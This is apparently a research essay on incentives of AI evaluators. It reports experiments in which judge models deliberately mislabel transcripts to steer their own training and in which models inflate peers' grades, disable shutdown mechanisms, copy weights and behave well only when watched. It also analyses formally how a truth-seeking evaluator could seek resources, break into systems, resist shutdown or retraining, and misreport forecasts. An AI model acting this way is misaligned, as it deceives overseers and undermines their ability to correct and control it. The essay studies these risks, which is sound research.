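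On the two safety benchmarks, the stakes prompts lowered the average share of "unsafe" verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt. The largest single drop on those benchmarks, 9.8 points, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It marked 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe with no stakes and 23.3% when told about deployment to millions. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter. Since it made them more lenient, as the other stakes prompts did, they suggest that the leniency comes from a general habit of avoiding conflict, not from reasoning about consequences.

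The design doesn't quite establish this. In all three prompts, a high score helps the model under evaluation avoid retraining, avoid withdrawal or win a wider release, so a judge that wanted to help that model would have been lenient every time. Other details make the result better evidence of a small bias than of a goal. Permanent withdrawal had no more effect than retraining, and a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 verdicts. The neutral prompt also lacked an extra sentence of similar length and urgency, so some of the shift may come from adding a paragraph marked as important.

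### Judges that change a label to change what follows

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts when the stated consequence of a label was reversed or left out. It used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt said developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models out of such behaviour. In the reversed version, it said they would do this with transcripts labelled "compliant". A third version left the consequence out. Each judge gave 90 verdicts per version.

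Under the standard prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Reversing the stated consequence cut this to 16.7%, and cut Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label did not change, so the stated consequence caused the difference. The judges' reasoning often fits this explanation. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 described the labelling scheme as an attack on the training process and treated its label as a way to resist it.

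This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI judge can act on an outcome goal, and the goal here was well-meaning. Like the judge that objects to a release threshold, these judges expected their developers to misuse a true label. In most cases they don't appear to have wanted anything for themselves, although Opus 4.8 sometimes described the training in its reasoning as a change to its own future versions.

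Part of the effect was ordinary misreading, since Mythos Preview was still wrong 27.8% of the time when no consequence was stated. In the cases that Lynch and colleagues inspected, the judges usually reasoned that refusing a bad instruction counted as following some higher one. A stricter definition ruled out that reading and reduced Mythos Preview's errors under the standard prompt from 85.6% to 6.7%. However, the model now gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to, so the drop does not mean that it had begun to label the transcripts correctly. Under the same definition, Opus 4.8 did become accurate, with 92.2% of its labels correct.

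Lynch and colleagues also tried the original definition with an explicit option to decline. Most Claude judges declined most of the time, and none gave the correct label. Under the standard consequence, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. When the consequence was reversed, no Claude judge gave the wrong label more than 3.3% of the time. A judge that found neither label acceptable could have declined. In one case Opus 4.8 considered declining and then chose the false label, reasoning that "the framing consequences matter more than a narrow reading".

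The pattern also appeared in longer tasks, where Petri's auditor model ran a whole simulation and then had to label the transcript. Under the standard consequence, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten. With the consequence reversed, both models and GPT-5.4 made no such errors in 30 runs. In one of the mislabelled runs, the auditor's written report described the refusal accurately, but a pipeline that read only the labels would have missed it.

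Judges from other developers changed much less. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. This doesn't mean they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and did not look as hard for cases that might tempt the others.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which a bad grade would get another AI model shut down. In one scenario, the evaluator scored 20 of the other model's outputs against a benchmark, and the researchers had made sure that an honest score would fall below the threshold for shutdown. In another, it graded a year of financial results that showed steady losses, for which the company's guidelines required the lowest grade. No one told the evaluator to protect the other model. It only learned about their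 past dealings, for instance from a company file.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study in which all eight models sometimes protected another model. They raised its grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, behaved well only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism 99.7% of the time for a model it had worked well with, but that figure doesn't measure false grading. In the grading tasks, Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its notes that this would lift the score over the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused, on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical.

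These results look more like an outcome goal than a habit of generous marking. Raising a grade and disabling a shutdown switch have little in common except that both can keep a model from being shut down. The researchers also measured false grading against a baseline, which controls for some ordinary leniency. But none of the scenarios made a high grade the cause of a shutdown, so the study lacks the reversal that makes the labelling experiments so informative. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre behind the research, says that "peer-preservation" describes the behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent.

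*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models and found the same general pattern, including more protection for models with a better working history. The size of the effect was less consistent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The behaviour therefore probably doesn't come from loyalty to other AI systems, and it might also occur when AI judges grade people's work.

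### Favouring one's own work

Much of the evidence that judges favour their own answers points to bias or to no fault at all, even though such judges seem to have an obvious stake. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, so it could count the cases where a judge preferred its own wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answers. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

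A judge that favours its own wrong answer may not be showing self-preference, because it probably found the question hard and may be guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares the judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same code changes either in a fresh conversation or right after writing them. In a fresh conversation, a working change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it, mainly because it gave broken code higher ratings.

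Telling the models that they had written the code had very little effect on the marks by itself, though it should have raised them if the models had been trying to protect their own work. The marks were most inflated when the code appeared in the model's own earlier output, and letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the inflation. This is what one would expect if the layout of the conversation triggers the bias. In practice, having the model review its code in a new conversation is a simple remedy that needs no change in the judge's goals.

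## How wanting a correct verdict leads to wanting evidence and resources

An evaluator that wants only a correct verdict has no motive to distort its report, but it will nearly always want more evidence. Its designers intend this up to a point, but the same desire could also lead it to seek computers, access and time that nobody meant it to have.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that seeing free evidence before a decision never lowers the decision's expected utility. The idea had already appeared in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

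Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through the proof step by step. Let $A_j$ be the acts open to an agent, $E_k$ the possible results of an observation, and $EU(A_j \mid E_k)$ the expected utility of an act once the agent has seen a result. An agent that acts without looking has to pick one act to cover every result, so the best it can expect is

$$\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\, EU(A_j \mid E_k).$$

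An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, and it expects

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k).$$

Looking at the evidence before acting is never worse than acting without it, because the agent could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would change which act is best.

For an evaluator, the acts are the reports $q$ it could give. Under the Brier loss, the best report is the evaluator's current belief, so any evidence that changes the belief also changes the best report. Seeing the evidence reduces the expected loss by the variance of the belief the evaluator will hold afterwards. Any evidence that bears on $Y$ therefore lowers its expected loss.

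### What a test is worth

Suppose the evaluator starts out 60% sure that a submitted program is correct. If it reports 0.6, its expected Brier loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. It can run a test that correct programs pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 20% of the time. (The test is imperfect in both directions, perhaps because a slow machine sometimes times out on good programs.)

The program passes with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, and the evaluator's belief then rises to $0.54/0.62$, or about 0.87. If the program fails, the belief drops to $0.06/0.38$, or about 0.16. Averaged over the two results, the expected loss is

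$$0.62 \times 0.87 \times 0.13 + 0.38 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 \approx 0.120.$$

One test halves the expected loss, but it can still mislead in a particular case. If a correct program happens to fail, the evaluator reports a 0.16 probability that the program is correct, and its loss is 0.71. Without the test, its loss would have been 0.16. Good's theorem is about the loss the evaluator expects before running the test.

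Further tests of the same quality, with independent errors, keep helping but by less and less. The last column adds 0.05 to the loss for each test.

| Tests | Expected loss | Saved by the last test | Expected loss plus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | – | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.232 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.271 |

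An evaluator that must fix the number of tests in advance runs one, because a second would cost 0.05 and save only 0.04. An evaluator that decides after each result whether to continue, but considers only the next test, also stops after one. If it plans further ahead, it runs a second test, because two conflicting results would leave it close to where it started, and a third test would then save about 0.12. It stops after the second test if the first two results agree.

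If testing carries no penalty, the evaluator never stops. After ten tests the expected loss is about 0.003, and an eleventh would still reduce it. The same applies to a verdict seeker, because its goal includes no penalty for testing.

How much testing a price prevents depends on how heavily the designers reward accuracy. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models an agent who is paid under a scoring rule and chooses how much effort to put into finding the answer, so as to maximize expected payment minus cost. Suppose the designers of the program judge multiply its reward for accuracy by ten to make it more careful, and leave the price of testing unchanged. The judge then tests more because the price is smaller relative to the reward. The price is now worth only 0.005 on the old scale, and an evaluator that fixes the number of tests in advance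 buys six instead of one.

An evaluator that reports a probability also has a reason to run tests that couldn't change an accept-or-reject verdict. After two passes, the evaluator is 97% sure that the program is correct. Failing one more test would still leave it 79% sure, so it would accept the program anyway, but either result would change the probability it reports.

### When free evidence is not worth having

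Good's proof assumes that looking affects the decision only through what the agent learns. Schwarz gives four cases in which this or a related assumption fails. In the simplest, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out beforehand who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. In another, an agent choosing between a black box and a white box can first look out of a window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put \$1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and \$2 in the white box if she predicted that it would not. The agent initially gives each prediction a 50% chance. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects \$1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted it would look, and takes the black box. By the agent's initial probabilities, the black box is worth only \$0.50, so it does better not to look,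 even though there is no charge for looking.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants paperclips but would give up most of them to stay ignorant. Someone who predicts its choices perfectly has given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would later hand one back for no further reward, and none otherwise. If the agent learns the prediction first, it won't hand one back, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, it will hand one back and end up with nine. This reasoning depends on evidential decision theory, a contested theory of choice that treats the agent's own act as evidence about what the predictor did.

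Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, which the agent should weigh like any other. Most hidden downsides, like suspense, don't affect a judge of programs, because its score depends only on the match. A version of the window case could still arise if programmers learned which tests the judge runs and wrote programs to pass them. But these are special circumstances that give little reason to expect a verdict seeker to usually refuse evidence.

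Good's argument is also limited because its agent updates its beliefs perfectly. A sandbox barely helped Deng and colleagues' untrained judge on hard problems, so access to evidence is much less useful to a system that hasn't learned to use it. This limitation should weaken as judges improve.

### From evidence to resources

For a judge of programs, evidence and computing power are nearly the same thing. A program's text, which the judge already has, mathematically determines whether the program solves a contest problem. A perfect reasoner would therefore need no tests, but an actual judge runs them because it can't work out all the consequences of what it has read. With more computing power, it could work out more of them.

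In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky argued that a question-answering AI would need goals, in reply to people who thought it would need none. Such a system has to plan what to learn, pick out what matters from its data and find the right answer among all possible answers. The goal of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals of getting efficient problem-solving strategies, better code and the necessary information. People overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but earlier they had to want a watch, earn the money for it and learn to turn their head.

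The example also shows a gap in the argument. The watch was bought long before the question, so the person answering now needn't buy anything. Similarly, training may find the good strategies, and the finished system may then just apply them. Yudkowsky allows that one can quibble about whether to call the process a goal, but insists that a powerful optimisation process has to exist somewhere. That seems right, but it matters a great deal for safety whether the process is a training run that engineers control or an evaluator that is free to act. An agentic judge that picks its own tests does at least some of the optimising while it runs.

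Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested how far the subgoals might go by imagining a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine might decide that it needs more computing power and take over the Earth's resources to build computers. The hypothesis was open at the time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day. The proof evidently didn't require the Earth's resources, but this doesn't refute the thought experiment, which is about a machine with one goal and no limits on its actions.

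Minsky's story relies on several assumptions, and so does any argument that a truth-only evaluator will grab resources:

1. More evidence and computing power would improve the verdict.
2. The evaluator can get them by acting.
3. Its objective charges it nothing for getting them.
4. It has enough time for the investment to pay off.
5. Other people bear the cost.

If all five hold, the evaluator does better by its own standard when it takes more evidence and resources than its designers intended, and the people harmed by this have no influence on its score. The argument doesn't assume malice or a mistake about the goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gives a formal version of the worry that agents with harmless goals may do harm through the side effects of pursuing them.

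Designers have the most control over what the evaluator can get by acting. They can run it in a sealed sandbox with a fixed allowance of computer time, so that it can't get a second machine. But the evaluator would still have a reason to want one, so safety would depend on the sandbox.

### What Tarsney proved

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely how far it is true that agents with almost any goal will seek power. He models an agent as moving through a decision tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

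Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility but whose values are unknown. He draws its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no pattern of values ruled out, and almost no chance that it is indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks how likely the agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions. The answer depends on how "more powerful" is defined.

| What makes one position more powerful than the other | Is the agent at least as likely to choose it? | Is it more likely to choose it? | Is it almost certain to choose it? |
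|---|---|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more (inclusion) | Yes | Yes | No |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction (interiority) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It satisfies inclusion once the outcomes in the other position are relabelled | Yes | Not always | No |
| It satisfies interiority once the outcomes in the other position are relabelled | Yes | Yes | No |

Relabelling is meant to capture the idea that power shouldn't depend on which outcomes an agent controls. Tarsney calls the answer mixed for inclusion with relabelling. In his counterexample, one path gives outcome A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The other path offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first path's lottery into one of the second path's two, so the second path counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers A to B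 takes the first path, and one that prefers B to A takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to take the more powerful path than the other.

The inclusion result applies to free information. An agent that gains information can still do whatever it would have done without it, so its set of lotteries never shrinks, though it may not grow, since some information is irrelevant. Tarsney notes the close connection with Good's theorem. The interiority result applies to resources such as money, energy and computing power if they make the agent better at pursuing any goal. Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous because it involves a good deal of idealisation. More computing power, for example, helps with some goals much more than with others.

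Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict, for every such random agent, which position it is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0) prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Predicting which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

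Real choices usually involve such trade-offs, so Tarsney thinks the truth in the convergence claim may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most of the agents he considers, unless it had serious downsides or their prospects were already very good.

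A verdict seeker's designers have stated its goal, so we don't have to treat the goal as randomly drawn. This makes the case that it would want information stronger than in Tarsney's general result, since relevant evidence directly improves its expected score. The case that it would want power in general is weaker, because even control over the world's money would help it only by providing evidence about one program or, where this is possible, by letting it influence the fact or its marking.

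### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Many things that would be useful to an agent would be foolish to pursue. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on convergence often conflate: that some things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the other two.

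Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue something just because it is useful to them, mainly because they have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This is a good reply to a general claim about intelligent agents, but it doesn't apply to a purely epistemic evaluator, which by definition has no other values. That leaves the evaluator without a reason to lie, but also without scruples to hold it back.

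Thorstad thinks that advanced systems will understand human values too well to pursue one badly specified goal regardless of the harm. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools. And if the refusal was sincere, the model had other aims despite being told to have only one. A judge built on such a model may well have scruples about how it gathers evidence, but it may then also have views about what should follow from its verdict, like the judges that mislabelled transcripts on ethical grounds.

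Gallow raises a different difficulty by asking which acts an AI would favour if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favour either. He does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get these things with few downsides. He answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say which acts would have few downsides for an agent with unknown desires.

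That answer is much weaker when the agent wants only a correct verdict. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and may prefer not to take time off to convert humanity's atoms into something else. That agent has a preference about how it spends its time. A verdict seeker has no such preference, so we know that only a lower expected score would count against an action for it.

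Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a verdict seeker, the natural account is that an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected score. Good's theorem then shows that free, relevant evidence promotes the goal. Objections to a general convergence thesis therefore leave the narrower argument about evidence largely intact. Any limits on that argument have to come from the evaluator's circumstances and the shape of its scoring function.

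### Deadlines, risks and a loss that stops at zero

One such circumstance is a deadline. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Similarly, suppose a judge must give a verdict in ten minutes and each test takes one minute. A second machine would double the judge's speed, but the judge could run more tests in total only if acquiring the machine took less than five minutes. Most ways to gain large amounts of computing power would take much longer.

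Whether an agent has a reason to seek more time depends on whether the deadline is part of its goal. The milk agent wants speed, so it has no reason to ask for more time. A verdict seeker whose operators set its deadline would score better with a later one, so it has a reason to get the deadline moved if it can. Giving it a preference for speed would remove that reason, but its goal would no longer be purely epistemic.

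The score also limits what the evaluator can gain. Its loss can't fall below zero, so further evidence can't reduce its expected loss by more than the current amount. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, the expected loss is at most 0.25. In the testing example, it starts at 0.24 and averages about 0.003 after ten tests.

An evaluator this close to its best possible score has little reason to take risks. Suppose it could break into a large computing cluster and settle the question for certain, but with probability $r$ somebody would catch it and shut it down before it reported, and a missing verdict counts as a loss of 1. If its only alternative is to report its starting belief, breaking in improves its expected score whenever $r$ is below 24%. After ten ordinary tests, breaking in helps only if $r$ is below about 0.3%. Giving an evaluator plenty of easily obtained, legitimate evidence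 therefore makes drastic measures much less attractive, at least when they might fail.

This saturation doesn't stop an agent from seeking more evidence when getting it uses no resources and carries no risk, because a gain of 0.003 is still more than nothing. This is why Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. But if getting the evidence takes time, carries risk or means passing up other evidence, those drawbacks will usually outweigh a gain that small.

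Saturation can also come late if each test is weak. Suppose correct programs passed a test 51% of the time and faulty ones 49%. One such test would cut the expected loss by only about 0.0001, and the evaluator would need roughly two thousand of them to match the first test in the example. Real tests also don't always have independent errors. If one faulty program in ten has a bug that the available tests never trigger, like the one in the shortest-route program, the expected loss can't fall below 0.0375 however often the evaluator runs them. The evaluator would then gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a formal proof or the contest's hidden tests, than from running the same tests again.

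Minsky's machine had a hard question of this sort, which partial evidence did little to settle. It would have had a strong reason to seek more computers until it found a proof, and almost none afterwards. A single question can therefore be dangerous if it is hard enough, the evaluator has a long time to work on it, and the evaluator is powerful enough for seizing resources to be practical.

### One question and an endless stream

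A long-run accuracy maximiser always has more uncertainty to reduce, because new questions keep arriving. Suppose it must give a probability for every program it receives and normally has time for two tests on each, for an expected loss of 0.080 per program. It could skip the tests on one program and use the time to gain control of extra machines. Its expected loss on that program would rise by 0.160 to 0.240, but the extra machines would let it run five tests on every later program, cutting its expected loss on each by about 0.058.

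If only one program matters to it, the scheme is a pure loss. If it cares equally about later programs, the scheme pays for itself after three of them. With a weight of $\gamma$ on each successive question, the total saving is

$$0.058\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 0.058\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which exceeds 0.160 once $\gamma$ is above about 0.73. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the saving is about 5.8, some 36 times the cost. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 it grows without limit, although the loss on any one program never goes below zero.

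The same arithmetic applies to stealing credentials, improving one's own code, or any other investment that makes many later verdicts a little better. The evaluator would also accept more risk to make such an investment. Whether a truth-only goal leads to power-seeking therefore probably depends most on how many questions the evaluator cares about. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can likewise always use more resources, and Gallow reports that Bostrom uses that case to argue that an agent can have reason to acquire unlimited resources.

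Developers can't infer $\gamma$ from an evaluator's past verdicts. If no investment was ever available during training, a system that cared only about the current program would have run the same tests and reported the same probabilities as one that cared about the next thousand. Scoring each case separately doesn't directly reward caring about later programs, but it doesn't prove that the system is indifferent to them.

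### Staying switched on

A verdict seeker needs to keep running until it has reported. If a missing verdict counts as a loss of 1, and there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off before it reports, preventing the shutdown is worth nearly 0.05 to an evaluator that expects to be right. Its operators can shrink this incentive by recording its current belief whenever they stop it. The evaluator then loses only the evidence it had yet to gather, which is worth about 0.003 after ten tests. After it reports, it has no reason to keep running unless it can still affect the fact it judged or how its verdict is scored.

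When an evaluator answers a stream of questions, whether it has a reason to resist shutdown depends on a constant in its score that has no effect on honesty. Suppose the evaluator adds up $-(Y-q)^2$ over the questions it answers, and unanswered questions count for nothing. Each answer then lowers its total or at best leaves it unchanged, so it loses nothing by being switched off. If the score is $1-(Y-q)^2$ instead, each good answer adds almost 1, so the evaluator has a strong reason to stay on and answer as many questions as it can. Both scores are strictly proper and reward exactly the same reports. A designer who checks only that the scoring rule rewards honesty could therefore add a constant and create an evaluator that resists shutdown.

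Tarsney supports a general presumption in favour of survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and with some idealisation it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Survival therefore usually gives an agent more options. His results allow for exceptions, and an evaluator that gains nothing from those options is one, because its goal is not drawn at random.

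An earlier theorem, by Turner and colleagues in 2021, counts goals in a similar way. It shows that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour acts that keep more states within reach, and being switched off leaves only one. Thorstad objects that this depends on how one draws the diagram. If we replace the single "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Either this is a real solution and the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same as being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it would do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if the same rewards were assigned to different outcomes.

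The objection works well against predictions based only on counting possible goals. It doesn't apply to the evaluator that earns almost a point for each good answer, because that evaluator's reason to keep running comes from its particular goal.

Whether an agent has reason to preserve its goal is more disputed. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour keeping them, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The dispute matters little for a verdict seeker that has already reported, because changing its goal can no longer make that verdict less accurate. A long-run accuracy maximiser would expect a successor with other aims to give worse verdicts. If it cares about those later verdicts, it has a reason to resist retraining, even when its developers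 only want it to gather evidence more considerately.

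## Changing the facts or the marking instead of the verdict

An evaluator scored on whether its verdict matches the fact can raise its score by correcting the verdict, or by changing the fact or the mark that stands in for it. It may therefore have a reason to interfere with the world even though its only goal is for the world and its verdict to agree.

### Influence diagrams

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to find such reasons using a diagram. A causal influence diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. A rectangle marks the agent's decision, an octagon marks the utility it tries to maximise, and circles mark everything else. Dotted arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop.

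The paper's main example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. Physical activity affects fitness, but the system can't observe it. It receives only a fitness tracker's step count, which depends on the user's activity and the tracker's firmware, and the walking distance that the tracker estimates from that count alone.

An agent has an incentive to influence a variable $X$ if also being able to choose how $X$ behaves would strictly raise its best expected utility. To find these incentives, we first erase the dotted arrow from any observation that adds nothing useful to the others. Here that is the walking distance, because the system already has the step count. We then look for a path that follows the arrows from $X$ to the utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that if there is no such path, the agent never gains from influencing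 $X$, as long as the diagram is right. They also proved that the agent does gain for at least some choices of probabilities and utilities when a path exists.

If the path does not pass through the decision, the agent has an incentive for direct control. For example, the calorie system would do better if it could make the user exercise more. If the path passes through the decision, the agent may have an incentive for information, meaning that changing $X$ would help it choose better. Updating the tracker's firmware, for instance, would make the step count more accurate and the recommendation more suitable. An agent can have both incentives for the same variable.

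An agent can want to observe something without wanting to influence it. The system could learn from dirty gym clothes that the user had been exercising, but dirtying them some other way would not make the user fitter. An agent can also have an incentive to change something it cannot change, as with the many agents that would gain from weaker gravity. The practical worry arises when there is a path from the decision to $X$ and another from $X$ to the utility, because the agent can then use its decision to change $X$.

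A question-answering system can be in this position when it makes predictions. Its reward depends on the question, its answer and the state of the world, and its answer affects the world because people read it. The state of the world affects the reward by a path that doesn't go through the system's answer, so the system has an incentive for direct control, and its answer lets it exercise that control. Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week, which frightens investors into causing the bankruptcy. They discuss one remedy, the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads.

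### The diagram for a judge of programs

In the contest task, the correctness of the program, $Y$, affects the test results. The judge sees those results and reports $q$, and both $q$ and $Y$ determine the score. The sandbox affects the score through the test results and the verdict, so the judge has an incentive to get better information, which explains its interest in faster machines and more tests. $Y$ also affects the score directly, so the judge would gain if it could choose $Y$. But the verdict can't affect $Y$, because whether the program is correct is a mathematical fact.

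The diagram changes if the question is about the future or if somebody else's mark, $M$, takes the place of $Y$ in the score.

| Question and scoring | Can the judge affect what determines its score? |
|---|---|
| Does this text solve the problem? A proof settles the score. | No |
| Will this program run for a month without crashing? | Yes, because the company acts on the verdict |
| Does this text solve the problem? A reviewer reads the verdict and then marks it. | Yes, by persuading the reviewer |
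| Does this text solve the problem? A label in a file settles the score. | Only if the judge can edit the file |

The 2019 theorem covers agents that make a single decision, so it strictly applies only to the final verdict. An agentic judge makes many decisions before that, and a full diagram would need a node for each, with arrows to everything its tools can reach. Hiding the verdict would prevent it from influencing whether the program crashes, but a judge that can change the company's servers could still affect that directly.

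### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose an evaluator gives the probability $q$ that a software project will succeed, and the company funds the project more generously the higher $q$ is. The chance of success is then $0.2 + 0.6q$. The evaluator's expected Brier loss is

$$(0.2+0.6q)(1-q)^2 + (0.8-0.6q)q^2 = 0.2 + 0.2q - 0.2q^2.$$

| Report $q$ | Chance of success after the report | Expected loss |
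|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |

Only a report of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, but that report gets the worst accuracy score. Reports of 0 and 1 score best, and both are false. An evaluator that reports 1 estimates the chance at 0.8. It misreports to improve its accuracy score, even though it has no stake in the project and no user to please.

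The earlier split of the expected loss explains this. If $f$ is the chance that results from the report, the expected loss is $(q-f)^2 + f(1-f)$. An honest report still makes the squared error zero, but here the report also changes $f(1-f)$, the uncertainty about the project. Reporting 1 adds a squared error of 0.04 but cuts the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16.

The evaluator is indifferent between 0 and 1, so something trivial could decide the project's fate. If the chance of success were $0.19 + 0.6q$, reporting 0 would give an expected loss of 0.19 and reporting 1 a loss of 0.21, so the evaluator would predict failure. The project would then have a 19% chance of success, compared with 47.5% after an honest report.

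### How often accuracy and honesty come apart

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, and call such a report a fixed point. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point short of certainty, they construct a case in which that is the only fixed point but a different report scores better. This happens even though, in their cases, the outcome's probability always changes by less than the report does.

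These are not rare exceptions. If the dependence of the chance on the report is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best report short of certainty is almost never a fixed point. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, calculus shows why. At a best report between 0 and 1,

$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $f'(q)$ is how fast the chance changes as the report changes. The error on the left is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or happens to be exactly one half.

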